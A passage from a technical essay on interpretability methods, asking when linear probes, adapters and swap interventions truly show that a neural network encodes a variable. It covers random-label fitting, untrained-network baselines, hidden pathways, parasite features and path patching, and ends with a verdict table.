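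The encodings found in trained Mamba models look different from onions. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studied models that had to look up values by their keys. Their compressed state was unintelligible when viewed directly, but projecting it onto the vocabulary approximately recovered the whole table of keys and values at once. An onion would suit this task poorly, because lookup needs access in any order. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), a prompt mentioned a Seattle landmark but never the city. A lens on the recurrent state of Mamba-2 kept ranking "Seattle" first for the rest of the prompt, even where a lens on the residual stream had lost it. The recurrent-state lens could evidently read this content without first removing anything from the state.

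*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct whole texts from the hidden states of a frozen Mamba, to find out which kinds of words the model forgets. Such a decoder could read either an onion encoding or an encoding in separate subspaces, so its success doesn't show which one Mamba uses. A more direct test would be to train a small Mamba on the repeat task and apply the scaled intervention, with the subspace swaps as a comparison.

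## Does the criterion exclude arbitrary maps?

Circles and onions from trained networks each pass at least one version of the criterion, but passing is little evidence that an encoding is real if made-up encodings pass too. The most extreme case is a random encoding. Suppose a researcher saves 16,384 hidden states from a language model and labels each one yes or no by tossing a coin. The network can't have encoded these labels, because the tosses came afterwards. Yet the labels pass the architecture version of the criterion, which requires only that some choice of weights could read the variable, because an MLP of ordinary size can read them perfectly.

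### Reading coin tosses

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any chosen outputs on any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. Their construction has $n$ neurons, which all compute the same weighted sum and differ only in their thresholds:

$$c(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot h - b_j)$$

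The vector $a$ gives each state a position on a line. If the states are sorted by position, with one threshold just below each, neuron $j$ outputs zero for every state before the $j$th. The output weights can then be set one at a time, with $w_1$ fixing the output for the first state, $w_2$ correcting the second without changing the first, and so on. For three states at positions 1, 2 and 3 with labels 1, 0 and 1, thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 require the weights 2, −6 and 10.

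With 4,096-dimensional states, an MLP of 16,384 neurons has over 130 million weights, but this construction needs only 36,864 separate numbers. The MLP could therefore read all 16,384 coin tosses, as long as normalisation doesn't make two states identical. Linear readers have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a linear model can generally fit any labels on as many points as it has dimensions. An output layer could therefore read coin tosses from 4,096 states.

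Training finds such solutions easily. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, after giving each photograph a random label from 1,000 categories. It learned 95.2% of the labels but scored 0.1% on new photographs, the same as guessing.

So the architecture version excludes nothing if the reader is tested on the states it was trained on. Testing it on new states excludes labels assigned by coin toss, but the new inputs must also differ from the training data in whatever the labels depend on. Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe did well on made-up tags even in text it hadn't seen, because each word had a fixed tag and the text contained words from training. The probe would have failed on unfamiliar words.

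Another option is to limit the reader. If the 16,384 positions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reader would need slopes of about 16,000 to separate neighbours with opposite labels, and a cap on its weights would prevent this. The milder penalties common in training don't reliably do so. When Zhang and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises large weights, two of the kinds of network they tried still fitted random labels perfectly, and a third did not.

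Neither remedy excludes an arbitrary variable that follows a rule. For example, two neurons with small weights can compute the exclusive-or of two unrelated features, and a reader that has learned it on some inputs will compute it correctly on all the others.

### Linear readability from random weights

Even a successful linear reader may owe its success to the width of the network. Take the ring, with "no" at radius 1 and "yes" at radius 2, and feed it to a layer of ReLU neurons whose weights are random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1. Averaged over many neurons, the output is

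$$\frac{\text{radius}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40 \times \text{radius}$$

because the neurons' weights point in all directions. With 1,000 neurons, the average is about 0.40 for "no" and 0.80 for "yes", and it rarely strays from these by more than 0.1. An average is a weighted sum, so a linear reader that extracted zero bits from the ring can read the answer after one layer that has learned nothing.

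Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, base their general argument on the older theory of random features, which shows that a linear readout of a wide enough random expansion of the input can recover any suitably smooth function of that input to any desired accuracy. In their simulation, a fixed random transformation scrambled two numbers. An untrained MLP about 100 neurons wide was enough for linear probes to recover both almost perfectly.

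Kutluozen and colleagues therefore propose three further measurements. The first, reverse predictivity, is the share of the hidden state's variance explained by a linear map from the variables to the state. If a state has a variable along one direction with variance 1 and something unrelated along another with variance 9, a probe recovers the variable exactly, for a forward $R^2$ of 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is only 0.1. For a single variable, the reverse $R^2$ can't exceed the share of variance in the state's leading direction, the one with the most variance. That share is 0.9 here, so they also report the reverse $R^2$ as a fraction of this maximum. The second measurement is whether the leading directions are linear functions of the variables. The third is whether a probe still works on a different kind of input.

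In the simulation, a network trained with weight decay had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.99 and one trained without it had 0.78, although probes decoded both perfectly. Untrained networks levelled off near 0.2. The researchers then tested DINOv3, a vision transformer, on drawings of four people and two animals in two visual styles, using probes to recover the figures' positions.

| Measurement | Pretrained | Untrained |
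|---|---|---|
| Forward $R^2$ | 0.88 | 0.33 (0.66 with a tuned probe) |
| Reverse $R^2$ | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse $R^2$ as a share of its maximum, one style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Random expansion did not explain all of the probes' success at a width of 768 dimensions, particularly for the small animals, whose positions the untrained network mostly lost. But random weights still gave a forward $R^2$ of 0.66, which is high enough that anyone who reported it without the comparison would probably describe it as evidence of learning.

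The comparison with an untrained network is more useful for the criterion than the reverse $R^2$, because a later layer can read a variable that accounts for very little of the variance, as Gurnee and colleagues showed with their swaps. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements also give low scores to variables encoded on curves. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had a higher forward $R^2$ but a lower reverse $R^2$.

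Swap tests also need an untrained network for comparison. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear alignment maps on language models with random weights, using a task that requires naming the person who receives something. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on held-out pairs of inputs, even though their theorem about unrestricted maps does not cover new inputs.

### What the trained weights rule out

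Under the frozen version, an MLP reads a yes-or-no variable if, for example, one of its trained neurons activates above some threshold for nearly every "yes" and below it for nearly every "no".

Few labellings can satisfy this. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 1,000 states and may then pick any of 16,384 neurons, any threshold, and either side of it as "yes". Each neuron puts the states in one order, which a threshold can cut in 1,001 places, so all the neurons together produce at most about 33 million labellings, or $2^{25}$. There are $2^{1000}$ possible sets of coin tosses. Even if the researcher accepts errors on 10% of the states, each labelling comes close enough to at most $2^{469}$ of these, so the chance of a match is below

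$$\frac{2^{25} \times 2^{469}}{2^{1000}} = 2^{-506}$$

Adapters undo much of this. A linear adapter on the 16,384 outputs could generally fit any labels on the 1,000 states, so the adapter version, like the architecture version, needs new inputs to exclude arbitrary labels. With an adapter in front of the MLP, almost every exclusive-or also passes the test. The adapter can place the sum $u + v$ of two stored values along a direction that raises the activation of one trained neuron and lowers that of another. A second adapter then adds the two activations to approximate $|u + v|$. This works with almost any trained weights, as long as the two neurons' weights differ. Allowing an adapter only after the reader is much stricter.

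### Stored and never read

The frozen version also excludes variables that are clearly not arbitrary. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine adding one neuron with no outgoing weights to a language model. Its value is −1 when the sentence's subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Gender has its own coordinate, so any reader with free weights could extract it, but no trained component responds to it.

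*Attention Deficits in Language Models* provides a less clear example from a trained model. It examined questions that the model had answered incorrectly. A linear probe on the last layer's states recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Only the output layer comes after those states, and it could have extracted the right answer if its weights had been different. The encoding therefore passes the architecture version of the criterion but fails the frozen version. However, the probe was trained on the model's mistakes, so it may have exploited regularities in how the model goes wrong.

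*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, probes could read the count from the final layer's object tokens, but changing those tokens did not affect the prediction. This is probably because attention no longer carried information from them to the token that produces the answer. In the middle layers, changing the object tokens did affect the prediction, although probes read the count from them poorly.

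A probe can also combine features the model uses with features it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe for the language model Gemma 2 9B into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed it in 6% of cases, and removing random features changed it in 1%.

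Rejecting these unused variables is a mistake only if the goal is to learn what a state contains. The architecture version suits that goal, provided other controls exclude encodings that a reader could compute itself.

### A procedure for testing an encoding

Passing the frozen version of the test shows that a trained component responds to a variable. Showing that the component reads the proposed encoding, and that the network's output depends on it, requires further evidence.

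1. Fit the encoding on one set of inputs and then leave it unchanged. Keep a second set that contains new words, names or other items that a map could have memorised.
2. Name the reader, and say which of its outputs should respond to the variable.
3. On the second set, estimate the usable information for readers of that architecture. Repeat the estimate with made-up labels and with an untrained network.
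4. Swap the variable between pairs of inputs from the second set, using the fixed encoding, and record whether the network's output changes as predicted.
5. Compare the reader's activations after each swap with its activations on unaltered inputs that have the swapped-in value.
6. Check that the change in output passes through the named reader.

The usual evidence has been usable information and swaps. The last two checks are less familiar, but without them a successful swap can be misleading.

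### Altered states outside the normal range

A swap combines parts of two hidden states into one that the network may never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with points on a circle. Combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point 1.41 times as far from the centre as either.

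For the ring, this would change the answer. The states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both mean "no". Replacing the first coordinate of $(0, 1)$ with that of $(1, 0)$ gives $(1, 1)$, for which $|a| + |b|$ is 2, above the threshold of 1.7, so the trained MLP would output "yes". A researcher who believed that the first coordinate held some other variable could take the changed output as evidence for that belief.

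Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which the swap gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. It has three ReLU neurons and gives the answer A if their activations sum to more than zero. Natural inputs of class A activate the first neuron or the second, and inputs of class B activate none. The researchers add the average difference between the classes to each B state:

| State | Neuron activations | Answer |
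|---|---|---|
| Natural A, two cases | (0.25, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| Natural B, two cases | (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0) | B |
| Altered B, two cases | (0, 0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

Both altered states give the answer A, but the first does so through a neuron that is inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues call such a part of a network a hidden pathway. They found that three common kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search, move the states of real models away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless, since changes along directions that a later layer's weights map to zero don't affect that layer.

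An obvious safeguard is to measure how far the altered state lies from natural ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this safeguard by planting hidden pathways in four language models. Each planted neuron computes a weighted sum and subtracts a threshold higher than the sum reaches on any of the benchmark's prompts. The neuron is therefore inactive on those prompts and can become active only when an intervention produces an unusual state. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to find out which successful interventions depended on them.

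Each safeguard's score is how often it ranked a false success, one that depended on a planted pathway, as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On a task with "he" and "she", the safeguard based on distance to the nearest natural state scored below chance in every model, between 0.21 and 0.46. The false successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones, possibly because a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision.

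Looking at the later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen recorded each neuron's range of activations on natural inputs with the same answer, reran the intervention with every neuron held within its range, and measured how much of the decision disappeared:

$$\text{hidden-pathway contribution} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{margin after the intervention} - \text{margin with neurons held in range})}{\text{typical natural margin}}$$

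The margin (the chosen answer's score minus the alternative's) scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The ring has the same difficulty, because at $(1, 1)$ the neurons for $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ both have activations that occur naturally for "no", but never together. For the planted pathways, projecting the activations onto nearby natural combinations raised most of the low scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, though not for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

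Methods that search for an encoding make the problem worse, because gradient descent will use a hidden pathway if that is easier than using the network's own mechanism. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways visibly affected individual neurons, 81 to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes depended mostly on them. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activations later in the network cut this share from nearly all to under 5%.

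The planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their range. The figure was higher for a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the directions most likely to hold the variable, where about 30% of successes on verb agreement depended on such neurons. A control with planted pathways showed that the check catches most pathways that take neurons out of range but almost none that keep them in range, so these figures can't rule out unusual combinations within the range.

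### Normal activity for the wrong value

The inert gender neuron shows why the comparison should use inputs matched on the claimed variable and not just on the output. Let $g$ be its activation, and let $m$ be a coordinate the model does use, producing a plural verb whenever $m$ is positive. Every test sentence has a singular subject, with $m = -0.5$. A male subject gives $(g, m) = (-1, -0.5)$ and a female subject gives $(1, -0.5)$.

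Now suppose an alignment map proposes that a single variable lies along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Replacing the man's value along this direction with the woman's adds $(1, 1)$ to his state:

$$(-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0,\ 0.5)$$

The verb becomes plural because the map uses gender to set how far it pushes the state along the number direction. The network then appears to have a variable that turns feminine subjects into plural verbs, but it has no such variable. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and proved that an invertible linear map can create one whenever the two directions separate the inputs and control the output clearly enough.

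After the swap, the later layers receive $m = 0.5$, which is normal for a plural subject. Comparing $m$ with its value on natural inputs that lead to plural verbs would therefore show nothing wrong, and the hidden-pathway measure would probably miss this case. But natural feminine subjects in the test have $m = -0.5$, so comparing $m$ with its value on those subjects reveals the mismatch.

The carry variable that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B's addition appears to be a parasite of this kind. Removing its two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same result as removing random subspaces (99.12% on average). This alone is weak evidence, because models can compensate for removed parts. The researchers also moved states to points across the subspace and recorded the outputs. The direction that separated inputs with a carry from those without was perpendicular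 to the direction that changed the answer. By contrast, in another model's genuine encoding of subject-verb agreement, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produces its own kind of verb.

### Following the effect through the reader

A swap changes a state that every later component can read. To find how much of the effect goes through the named reader, one can give it the altered state while all the others receive the original. This is a form of path patching, which *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes as tracing the causal route as well as the set of components involved. If $D$ is the difference between the scores of the two answers, the reader's share is

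$$\text{share} = \frac{D_{\text{reader only}} - D_{\text{original}}}{D_{\text{all components}} - D_{\text{original}}}$$

If the difference is −2 originally, 3 when every component receives the altered state, and 2 when only the reader receives it, the share is 0.8. The reverse experiment gives the altered state to every component except the reader, which receives the original. The two shares need not add up to 1, because later layers combine the outputs of several components and may compensate for a change in one of them.

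This check catches the case in which an MLP could read the ring, and even responds to it, but the output changes because an attention head has copied another trace of the answer. It doesn't catch a parasite if the researcher has identified the component that reads number, so comparing activations for the same value is still necessary in that case.

### Verdicts

The table assumes that readers are tested on new inputs and that each reader, except for the onion's, is a single attention head or MLP. The adapter version allows linear maps before and after the trained reader. The untrained network is wide compared with the number of variables underlying its input.

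| Encoding | Architecture version | Adapter version | Frozen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Passes, even if the network never uses the variable | Passes if a trained component responds to its direction |
| Circular | Passes | Passes | Depends on the variable: neurons in Llama 3.1 8B read remainders, but its later layers ignore positions between weekdays |
| Onion, whole list | Fails for an output layer, passes for a GRU that receives its own outputs | The same | Passes for the trained GRU when it receives its own outputs |
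| Exclusive-or of two stored values | Passes for every pair | Passes for nearly every pair | Passes only for pairs that the trained MLP combines |
| Scrambled labels | Fails, though it passes on the states used for fitting | Fails, with the same exception | Fails |
| Smooth property of the input in an untrained network | Passes | Passes | Fails, apart from chance matches |
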